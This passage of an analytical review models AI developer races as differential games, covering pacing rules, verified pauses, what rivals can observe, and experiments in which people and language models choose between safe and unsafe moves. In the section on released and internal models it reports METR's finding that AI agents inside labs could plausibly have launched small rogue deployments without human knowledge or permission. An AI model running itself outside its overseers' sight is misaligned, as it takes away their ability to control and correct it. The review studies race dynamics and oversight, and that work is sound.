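This is what developer 1 expects to lose to disaster over the rest of the race, discounted to date t. A method that cuts all later hazard by 1 percent is worth 1 percent of that loss. For example, suppose the race is worth 100 to the developer for as long as it continues, and the discount and hazard rates are each 0.01 a month. The expected loss is 50, so the method is worth 0.5 if it is ready today. If it will be ready in two years, it is worth only 0.31 today, because it gives no protection in the meantime. An open-loop developer therefore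 has a reason to do safety work early, unless it expects to become much better at that work later.

A Markov developer counts the same returns, plus the value to itself of its rival's responses. The table lists the most likely responses, based on the earlier models.

| Developer 1 does more | Developer 2 responds with | Return to developer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work | Less capability work | Rises |
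| Capability work | More safety work | Rises |
| Safety work | Less safety work | Falls |
| Safety work | More capability work | Falls |

The response in the third row is free-riding on a shared stock, and the one in the fourth is risk compensation. If all four responses occur, developers that watch each other do capability work earlier and safety work later.

### A race with both investments

A made-up race in two rounds gives an idea of the sizes. In the first round, developer i builds kᵢ units of capability and does sᵢ units of safety work. In the second it adds mᵢ and zᵢ. Its total capability is Kᵢ, and G is the total capability of both developers minus all the safety work they have done. Developer i's payoff is

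Kᵢ(390 − K₁ − K₂) − ½(kᵢ² + mᵢ² + sᵢ² + zᵢ²) − ½G²

In this model, danger lowers payoffs but does not end the race. The danger depends only on the final gap, so developers with fixed plans have no reason to prefer one round to the other.

| | Capability per developer, by round | Safety work per developer, by round | Gap after round one | Final gap | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plans | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | 20 | 40 | 14,100 |
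| Each sees the first round | 62.9, 37.7 | 25.2, 50.3 | 75.5 | 50.3 | 13,453 |
| Joint optimum | 39.4, 39.4 | 35.1, 35.1 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 15,381 |

When the developers can see each other, total capability hardly changes and total safety work falls by about 6 percent. The timing changes far more, with each developer building 25 more units of capability and doing 25 fewer units of safety work in the first round than in the second.

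The rival's second-round choices explain both shifts. For each extra unit of early capability, the rival later builds a seventh of a unit less capability and does a fourteenth of a unit more safety work. The reduction in capability accounts for about 21.6 of the 25 units of capability shifted, and the added safety work for 3.6. For each extra unit of early safety work, the rival later does two sevenths of a unit less safety work (free-riding) and builds a fourteenth of a unit more capability (risk compensation). Free-riding accounts for 14.4 of the 25 units of postponed safety work and risk compensation for 10.8. A game with only one kind of investment would leave out the rival's safety response to capability and its capability response to safety, which are the smaller response in each pair.

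Developers would have more reason to work on safety early if danger in the first round mattered too. Suppose each also loses half the square of the gap after round one. With fixed plans, each developer does 43.7 units of safety work in the first round and 37.4 in the second, for the reason Gan gives. When they can observe each other, each does 40.1 in both rounds. Observation again delays safety work, but here only enough to make the two rounds equal. So even if all four responses are as expected, a developer that observes its rival may still do plenty of safety work early, though less than under a fixed plan.

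Developers could respond to each other in different ways. A rival that sped up when it fell behind would lower the return on investing early in capability. If disaster was very likely and would end the race, one developer's safety work could encourage the other's. Developers that watched each other would then have a reason to do safety work earlier.

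## Why strategies based on the current state can give opposite answers

Markov strategies have so far led to opposite predictions. Developers that can see the safety gap do less safety work than they would under fixed plans, while developers that can see each other's capability may hold back where they would race under fixed plans. The two games differ in their payoffs and in the shape of their rules. In the safety-gap game the rule is smooth, so a slightly smaller gap leads the rival to do slightly less work. Under the pacing rule, a developer that falls even slightly behind switches from pacing to top speed, so a small advance by its rival brings a large response. The same game often has some equilibria with smooth rules and others with rules that jump.

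### Other rules for closing the safety gap

The linear rule for the safety gap came from assuming that each developer's work is proportional to the gap. Without that assumption, let φ(x) be the rate at which each developer works when the gap is x, and C(x) the cost of the game to each. The last unit of work costs φ and saves C′(x), so the two must be equal. The Bellman equation then becomes

rC = ½qx² − (3/2)φ²

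and differentiating it gives

φ′ = (qx − rφ)/(3φ)

With q = 1 and r = 0.1, the linear rule φ = 0.561x solves this equation. So do many other rules, because almost any starting point has a solution curve through it. At a gap of 10, for example, each developer works at a rate of 5.61 under the linear rule, but other solutions give rates of 5.5 and 5.7. Near that gap, the equation provides no basis for choosing one solution over another.

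The differences appear at smaller gaps. On the curve through 5.7, the Bellman equation gives each developer a cost of about 13 at a gap of 10, which is impossible because even the best joint plan costs 24.4. On the curve through 5.5, work falls to zero while the gap is still about 2.1, and the curve does not continue to smaller gaps. Leaving the gap there forever would cost each developer about 21. If the developers used the linear rule below 2.1, closing the rest of the gap would cost each of them only about 1.2, so either would benefit from doing the little extra work needed to bring the gap below 2.1.

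Switching from one curve to another doesn't produce another rule that works. The cost must be the same just above and just below the switch, or a developer would gain by crossing it sooner or later than the rule says. In this game, equal costs at the same gap mean equal rates of work, so the two curves can't differ at the switch. The linear rule is therefore the only symmetric rule that works at every gap, and the figure of 0.561 does not depend on assuming linearity.

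### A gap that can also grow

The conclusion changes if AI progress keeps widening the gap. Suppose it adds 20 units a year, so that the gap changes at the rate 20 − s₁ − s₂ and each developer must work at a rate of 10 to hold it steady. The equation for the rule becomes

φ′ = (x − 0.1φ)/(3φ − 20)

and the costs at a given gap now allow two different rates of work. At a gap of 0.5, rates of 10 and 3.3 imply the same cost, so a rule can jump from one to the other.

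| | Long-run gap | Cost to each developer, starting from a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 0.5 | 501 |
| Fixed plans | 1.0 | 502 |
| Linear Markov rule | 6.6 | 668 |
| Markov rule with a jump | 0.5 | 501 |

Under the rule with a jump, each developer works at a rate of 10 when the gap is exactly 0.5. When the gap is below 0.5, each works at about 3.3, and the gap returns to 0.5 within weeks. When the gap is just above 0.5, each works at slightly less than 10, so the gap slowly grows to about 1.5.

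Neither developer gains by departing from this rule. If developer 1 worked harder and pushed the gap below 0.5, developer 2 would cut its work by two thirds. If developer 1 let the gap widen slightly, it would save 10 per unit of work left undone but lose just as much from the slow deterioration that followed.

The same developers with the same payoffs can thus do much worse or slightly better than under fixed plans, depending on which rule they follow, even though both rules respond only to the current gap. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* shows that a rival's response works like added impatience under linear rules, but this result does not extend to the rule with a jump.

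The rule that sustains the good outcome holds only if the developers cannot easily start afresh after the gap slips. If the gap slipped to 0.6, both developers would save about 0.45 by agreeing to hold it there instead of letting it drift to 1.5. But if developer 1 expected such an agreement, it would let the gap slip in the first place, because it would save about 1 in safety work, and a permanent gap of 0.6 costs only 0.55 more than one of 0.5.

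### Nonlinear rules in markets and pollution

Economists first studied this multiplicity in a model of two firms whose market price adjusts gradually to their output. *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices* (Fershtman and Kamien, 1987) shows that as the adjustment becomes almost instantaneous, the open-loop price approaches the price in Cournot's model, where firms choose their output once and simultaneously. Under the paper's feedback rules, which respond to the current price, the price stays below the Cournot price, so firms compete harder.

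*Nonlinear strategies in dynamic duopolistic competition with sticky prices* (Tsutsui and Mino, 1990) adds a ceiling on the price and allows nonlinear rules. If the ceiling is not too high, the firms can sustain a higher price than under the linear rule. Some of these equilibria come close to collusion, as *On a Nonlinear Feedback Strategy Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* notes. That paper extends the result to a game whose payoffs do not depend on the state.

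Dockner and Long (1993), in *International Pollution Control*, applied the method to two countries that share a stock of pollution. The game is the one de Zeeuw uses. Dockner and Van Long's working paper of 1991 finds a whole range of long-run stocks that nonlinear rules can support. If A is the emission rate each country would choose if pollution were harmless, δ is the rate at which the stock decays, and γ measures the damage, their formula for the lower end of the range simplifies to

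2A(2r + δ) / [δ(2r + δ) + 4γ]

This is the stock that cooperating countries would choose if their discount rate were 2r instead of r. With the numbers used for de Zeeuw's example, nonlinear rules can bring the long-run stock down almost to 1.21, compared with 1.62 under open-loop plans and 1.90 under the linear rule. As the discount rate falls to zero, the lower end of the range approaches the cooperative stock.

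Dockner and Van Long conclude that countries can reach the cooperative stock without trigger strategies or any kind of retaliation. Rubio and Casino later found that this works only if the stock starts above the cooperative level. A more serious problem is that the nonlinear rules cover only some levels of pollution. If one country pushed the stock outside that range, the rules would not define the other country's response, so there is no way to check whether the first country would gain. Rowat (2006), in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, avoids tailoring the range of states to each candidate rule in this way.

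### Letting rules jump

Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, fix this problem differently. They allow each player's rule to jump at a finite number of states and specify what happens at each jump, so that every combination of rules has a payoff. They characterise all the symmetric Markov perfect equilibria of the pollution game and find that adding jumps extends many of the earlier partial rules to every pollution stock.

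Their main example has five identical powers, a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year and a stock of atmospheric carbon. As in their 2020 paper, the only continuous equilibrium does poorly. In this example, that equilibrium is the linear rule with emissions cut off at zero, and it gives the players no higher payoffs than any other equilibrium whose payoffs vary continuously with the stock. Choosing the best equilibrium closes 50 to 100 percent of the welfare gap between the linear rule and full cooperation.

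The best equilibria in the climate game work like the rule with a jump in the safety-gap game. Each country keeps its emissions low while the carbon stock is at a favourable level, because a higher stock would lead every country to emit more and the stock would gradually rise. Jaakkola and Wagener trace such rules to Fudenberg and Tirole's work on Spence's capacity race. Firms in that race could not undo their investment, whereas a single country in the climate game could bring the stock back down after a small increase but would not want to.

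Jumps can also lead to worse outcomes. In some equilibria, payoffs themselves fall sharply when the stock passes a certain level. Above that level, every country emits heavily because no country could stop the rise by cutting its own emissions. If the stock is already high, these equilibria can be worse than the linear one. AI developers could face a similar problem if several were above the safety threshold, since a pause by one would not remove the danger from the others.

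The best equilibrium may depend on the starting stock. Schumacher, Reddy and Engwerda prove a sufficient condition for symmetric equilibria in games of this type. According to Jaakkola and Wagener, these three authors show that players can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff from every stock at once, but the closer they get, the more jumps their rule needs. Actual developers could hardly coordinate on such a rule.

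These results cover identical players and a single stock, whereas an AI race has at least three stocks and usually a leader and a follower. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), which models unequal regions, assumes that payoffs vary smoothly with the state because discontinuous rules are very hard to handle when players differ. Rincón-Zapatero likewise allows only smooth rules that lead to a single path. Theorists have good mathematical reasons for these assumptions, but the assumptions rule out any restraint enforced by discontinuous rules.

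One of Jaakkola and Wagener's conditions would also exclude something close to pacing. In their symmetric equilibria, players never push the state up from below a jump and down from above it, as developers do when they race below the safety threshold and pause above it. The condition requires each player's payoff to be strictly concave in its own action, which makes alternating between two actions worse than taking their average. It does not apply to Fudenberg and Koh's race, where speed does not directly reduce a developer's payoff and racing half the time produces the same capability as developing steadily at half speed.

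### When the rules leave the path open

When a strategy jumps from one action to another, it can be unclear what will happen if every firm follows it. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm paces when its capability equals the safety threshold and races at every other level. Suppose both firms start at zero capability, and the threshold starts at 1 and rises at half their top speed. The firms reach the threshold after two units of time, when their capability and the threshold both equal 2.

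They might then stay on the threshold, pacing as the rule requires, or they might race past it. The rule requires them to pace at the moment they cross, but speed at a single moment adds nothing to capability, and immediately afterward they are above the threshold, where the rule requires them to race. Both paths follow the rule, but two units of time later, capability is 3 on the first path and 4 on the second.

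Fudenberg and Koh deal with this in two steps. First, they specify which paths a pair of rules allows. At each state, the firms may develop at the speeds the rules prescribe there, at the speeds they prescribe at states arbitrarily close by, or at any average of these. This guarantees that at least one path exists from every state. In the example, a firm on the threshold may develop at any speed between pacing and racing, so it can follow the threshold for any length of time and then race.

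The answer depends on how a model treats a rule's value at a single point. Jaakkola and Wagener's payoffs depend on a rule's values on either side of a jump and ignore its value at the jump itself, so a firm that paces only when exactly on the threshold counts as one that always races. Fudenberg and Koh keep the value the rule prescribes at the threshold, so the path along the threshold remains possible.

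Second, when a pair of rules allows several paths, each firm values the pair by the path that is best for itself. An equilibrium outcome must give both firms these values on the same path. With the numbers used earlier for this race (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3) and a constant hazard of 0.7, firm 1 does best in the example when it races on while firm 2 stays on the threshold, which gives firm 1 a value of 0.455. Firm 2 prefers the reverse. No path gives both firms 0.455, so no outcome in the example meets the requirement. At a hazard of 1.2, both firms prefer to pace together, and the requirement selects that path.

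Steg's model of factory investment has the same problem. Each firm's strategy sets a minimum capacity that depends on demand and on its rival's capital, and the firm builds whatever it needs to reach it. Suppose two firms have 10 units each, and each will expand to 20 as soon as the other has more than 10. Both firms follow their strategies if neither expands, but also if both expand to 20 at the same instant. Steg requires an equilibrium to have an outcome that both strategies allow, and each firm must do at least as well in that outcome as in any other its rival's strategy allows.

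Strategies that depend on history have the same problem. Suppose each developer paces unless its rival has raced at some earlier moment. Both might pace forever, or both might pace until noon on some day and race at every moment after it. The second outcome is consistent with their strategies because, at any moment after noon, each developer's rival has already raced. Neither raced first, because continuous time has no first moment after noon. Simon and Stinchcombe's *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (1989), a standard treatment of such difficulties, models continuous time as the limit of games in which players act at separate dates with ever shorter intervals between them.

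### Whether the best path favours restraint

Having the developers act at separate dates is one way to test Fudenberg and Koh's convention of choosing the best path. Of the two developers that race only after seeing the other race, neither can race first, so both pace at every date, however short the intervals. The convention gives the same answer whenever both developers prefer joint pacing, so it adds no bias here.

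The best-path convention favours restraint in the example of firms that pace only when exactly on the threshold. At a hazard of 1.2, it selects pacing, even though firms that move in small steps would almost always step over the threshold without landing on it and then keep racing.

The full pacing strategy is more robust because it prescribes a pause for tied firms slightly above the threshold. But it also allows a path that its designers presumably did not want. When one firm leads slightly above the threshold, the follower races and the leader pauses. If the firms keep swapping the lead by tiny amounts, each races half the time, and both advance at half of top speed. If the threshold rises more slowly than that, for example at a speed of 0.4, the firms move further above it into danger until they reach the point where the strategy prescribes racing for both. With a hazard of 0.7, this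 path is worth about 0.349 to each firm, less than pacing (0.385) or racing from the start (0.370).

The convention discards the drifting path because the firms prefer pacing. If they feared ending up on the drifting path, racing would look better to them. Slow reactions could produce something similar in practice, since a follower that noticed too late that it had caught up would overshoot and take the lead. Developers could probably avoid this by slowing down as they caught up and stopping slightly short of the threshold.

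Fudenberg and Koh also value a firm's departure from the strategy by the best path that its rival's rule allows. This makes departures more attractive and any equilibrium harder to sustain. Pacing passes this test whenever the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff.

Choosing the best path also doesn't remove the bad equilibria. If both developers race in every state, their rules allow only one path, so there is no better one to choose. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium between the two cutoffs. The firms in Steg's model also get the best outcome their strategies allow, but they can still end up in the preemption trap, where new investment earns them nothing. The convention can settle which path follows from a given pair of rules, but the developers must still adopt a pair that allows restraint.

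## What developers can see of each other, and how players behave in experiments

A developer can follow a rule like pacing only if it can observe the quantities the rule depends on. To race when it is behind and slow down when it is level, it must know how far along its rival is. Customers and competitors can test the models a company has released, but the company may already be using a better one internally.

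### Released models and internal models

Rivals learn from a public release how capable a developer was when it finished the model, but not how fast it is advancing now or how much it spends on safety.

METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also told METR privately how they used and monitored AI and how quickly they were progressing, so METR learned something about both capability and actions at all four.

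The companies learned much less about one another. METR wrote a private report for each, let each decide which of its own secrets could appear in the public version, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. Any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, so even if it had published everything, a developer relying on these reports would have gone more than six months between observations, like one that sets its budget for a fixed period before looking at its rivals again.

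When Fudenberg and Koh let developers hide their internal models, they assume that these models create no risk until deployment. But METR also concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not highly robust ones. If internal models are already dangerous, a developer may be exposed to risk from its rival's lead before it can see that lead.

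### The pacing commitments of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon said they supported this. Other developers can't learn a company's capability or actions from such a statement, since a company can make it while racing.

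According to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI, Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These evaluators could see both a company's capability and its actions, and might learn of a new training run long before the public saw the resulting model. However, evaluators at Anthropic do not work for OpenAI, which can respond only to what it is told.

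Evaluators could support pacing by telling a company's rival only whether the company had exceeded an agreed speed, while keeping its methods and exact capability secret. The rival would learn about the company's action but not how close the race was, and revealing a close race can itself be dangerous. If evaluators reported only on the quality of the company's safety work, the company might become safer, but its rival still could not make its own restraint depend on the company's speed.

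More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signers asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on tools for controlling the speed of frontier development. Developers learn nothing about each other from the letter, but they might from the tools if those included a way to verify how fast a company was training new models.

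### How long an inspected pause can last

Inspection may become less effective during a pause, even if the inspectors work as well as before. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that agree to stop capability research and continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind, and either country might secretly resume capability research.

If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the gap G closes at the rate a + δG, where a is the follower's own research and δG is what it learns from the leader. With a constant, the follower catches up after

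ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. This is longer than its initial lag because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. In Gan's calibration, it needs 12 months.

Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower catches up in 8.6 months if it breaks the agreement after one year, but in 5.7 months if it does so after two. The capability gap when the secret programme starts is the same in both cases, so a developer that watched only the gap would not notice that it had less time to respond. A Markov rule for such a pause therefore has to include compute in the state.

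Inspectors look for secret research and find it at a rate of m per month. If they find it before the cheating country catches up, the other country resumes development and both race. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2, a race 1, and waiting while the other cheats 0.6. Cheating does not pay if

1 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

where w is the number of months available to respond. This requires mw to be at least 0.383. With 12 months to respond, a 32 percent chance of detection in time is enough. The agreement can therefore deter a country that weighs its expected payoff, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

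Inspection at a rate of m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This limits m to 0.056, so the countries must have at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause. After that, inspection could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than accept the loss.

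| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

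The last row is discouraging for a race between similar developers. A follower with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, which leaves too little time to respond. If the developers were equally capable, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. Inspection could not then deter cheating, unless the cheater needed a larger lead to gain a decisive advantage. If it needed a lead equal to a year of full-speed progress, cooperation would be supportable for 12.4 months.

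These dates depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of inspection and the 12 months that the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, though in practice a false alarm could start a race. The finding that the time to respond shrinks rests on fewer assumptions, mainly that compute keeps growing during the pause. An agreement that also stopped compute growth would remove this cause of the shrinking response time.

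The model also treats catching up with the paused leader as a strategic victory. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first month overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes after its scheduled 36-month pause and still reaches the final level of capability first. The example therefore works only if the follower's temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The example also assumes milder risks than the scenario from which Gan takes the lag. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to race isn't credible. As in the pacing model, too much danger can undermine the punishment that supports restraint. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, and the threat can sustain cooperation until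 month 10.4.

### People in a two-player race

In these models, players always choose the best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they can see a rival's every move. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as competing companies.

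In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advanced a participant's company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Each company earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

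The company with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. Only a winner or a company that tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the company's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Even with the highest maximum, participants have a strong incentive to play Unsafe once. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two participants who always play Safe earn 59 units each. If one plays Unsafe once and the other doesn't respond, the one who played Unsafe wins outright with 110.4 units but has a 10 percent chance of losing them, for an average of 99.4. If both play Unsafe throughout, they average 6.8 each.

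From the second round onwards, participants played Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted in advance that participants would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and their findings about how participants responded to each other come from exploratory analysis.

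### Time, the gap and the rival's last move

Participants' choices were evidence against open-loop play, in which a player fixes a plan at the start and ignores the rival's moves. The rival's last move was the clearest predictor of a participant's choice in the main analysis. For a participant who had just played Safe and was at the average gap, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. Because the pairs were random, the rival's moves would predict the choices of a participant with a fixed plan only if people tended to change their play in the same rounds.

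It is weaker evidence for history-dependent strategies. The future of this race depends on the round, on how many Unsafe moves each participant has made and on how much each has earned, but not on the order of the moves. So a participant using a Markov strategy would respond to a rival's Unsafe move because it changed the totals, and would respond the same way if the rival had made the move earlier. The main analysis controls for the gap in steps (half the difference in Unsafe moves) but not for the round or the participant's own accumulated risk, so the apparent effect of the rival's last move may partly reflect these.

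The estimate also depends on the statistical method. The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han specified in advance allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe play than others. Under that analysis, the odds of an Unsafe move are only about 1.3 times as high after the rival plays Unsafe, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Evidence about the gap is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played Safe, each step of lead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of playing Unsafe, but this result is significant only when the analysis includes the participant's first move. When the participant had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. This may be partly because Unsafe moves create a lead, so the people ahead are often those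 who take more risks.

Participants who were behind also had a reason to play Unsafe besides fear of losing. Only a winner or a tied company could suffer a setback, so a participant who was sure to lose could play Unsafe without risk and earn more in every round. For real AI developers, however, a shared disaster would hurt the follower as much as the leader.

### Language models in the same race

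*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each in 30 races against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. It was 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, close to the human average of 56 percent, and ranged from 73 to 83 percent for Google's three Gemini models.

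The same study compared how well five facts predicted each player's next move. It fitted one statistical model to the humans' moves and a separate one to each language model's moves, then calculated each fact's share of the predictive weight. The table gives these shares for humans and four of the language models.

| | Rival's last move | Gap | Round | Maximum risk | Own last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
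| Humans | 48% | 14% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 4% | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5-nano | 4% | 44% | 33% | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7% | 13% | 24% | 40% | 16% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of the model's next move. Two developers could likewise cut corners equally often but respond quite differently to news about a rival. Researchers therefore cannot tell which kind of strategy a player is using from its average rate of risky behaviour.

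A fact can have most of the weight in a model that predicts poorly, so the shares need careful reading. The statistical model for humans performs only slightly better than chance, and the one for GPT-5-nano misses nearly all of its rare Unsafe moves. Claude Opus 5's moves are easier to predict, because it played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The rival's last move has 43 percent of the weight for Opus 5, but only because both players were copies of it and behaved the same way. Opus 5 could have chosen its whole plan at the start, which would make it more like an open-loop player.

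A language model must also keep track of the state of the race to respond to it. Pham and colleagues tested this with a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state correctly only 37 percent of the time and updated it correctly only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may do much better, but a sensible-looking series of moves is not enough to show that a model is tracking who is ahead.

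Instructions can affect how models play more than anything that happens in the race. When the researchers told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, the boldest instructions led to 50 to 98 percentage points more Unsafe play than the most cautious. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano without such an instruction played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. With the bolder instructions, it played Unsafe more often when leading or tied for the lead than when last. The researchers suspect that this is because Unsafe play put it in the lead, as may also have happened in the human experiment. If companies delegated decisions about a race to such models, the instructions they gave could determine how risky the race became.

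### From a £2 prize to a company

The stakes in these experiments were small, and the language models had no money to lose. Human participants spent about 20 minutes on the study and could earn a bonus of at most £5. The executives, boards and investors who make an AI company's decisions can take months to study a rival and may lose their jobs or fortunes if they misjudge it. They might respond more carefully than the participants did, or find it harder to change course.

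A setback in the game also took only the winner's earnings, so neither player had reason to fear the other's carelessness or stood to gain from the other's safety work. The experiments therefore cannot test whether developers free-ride on each other's safety research, or whether fear of a shared disaster leads them to hold back together. Participants also had to set safety and speed with a single choice, while a company can add safety researchers without slowing its capability work.

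In both studies, every player saw the rival's moves and progress, so neither study compares a visible race with a hidden one. Hiding the rival's progress from half the pairs would test whether observation makes people more or less cautious. Distinguishing Markov from history-dependent strategies would take another change, because in the present game anyone who sees a rival advance 1.5 steps knows it played Unsafe. If luck sometimes gave a Safe player the extra half step, researchers could check whether people respond differently to a rival that played Safe and got lucky than to one that played Unsafe, when both have the same lead and the same risk of a setback.
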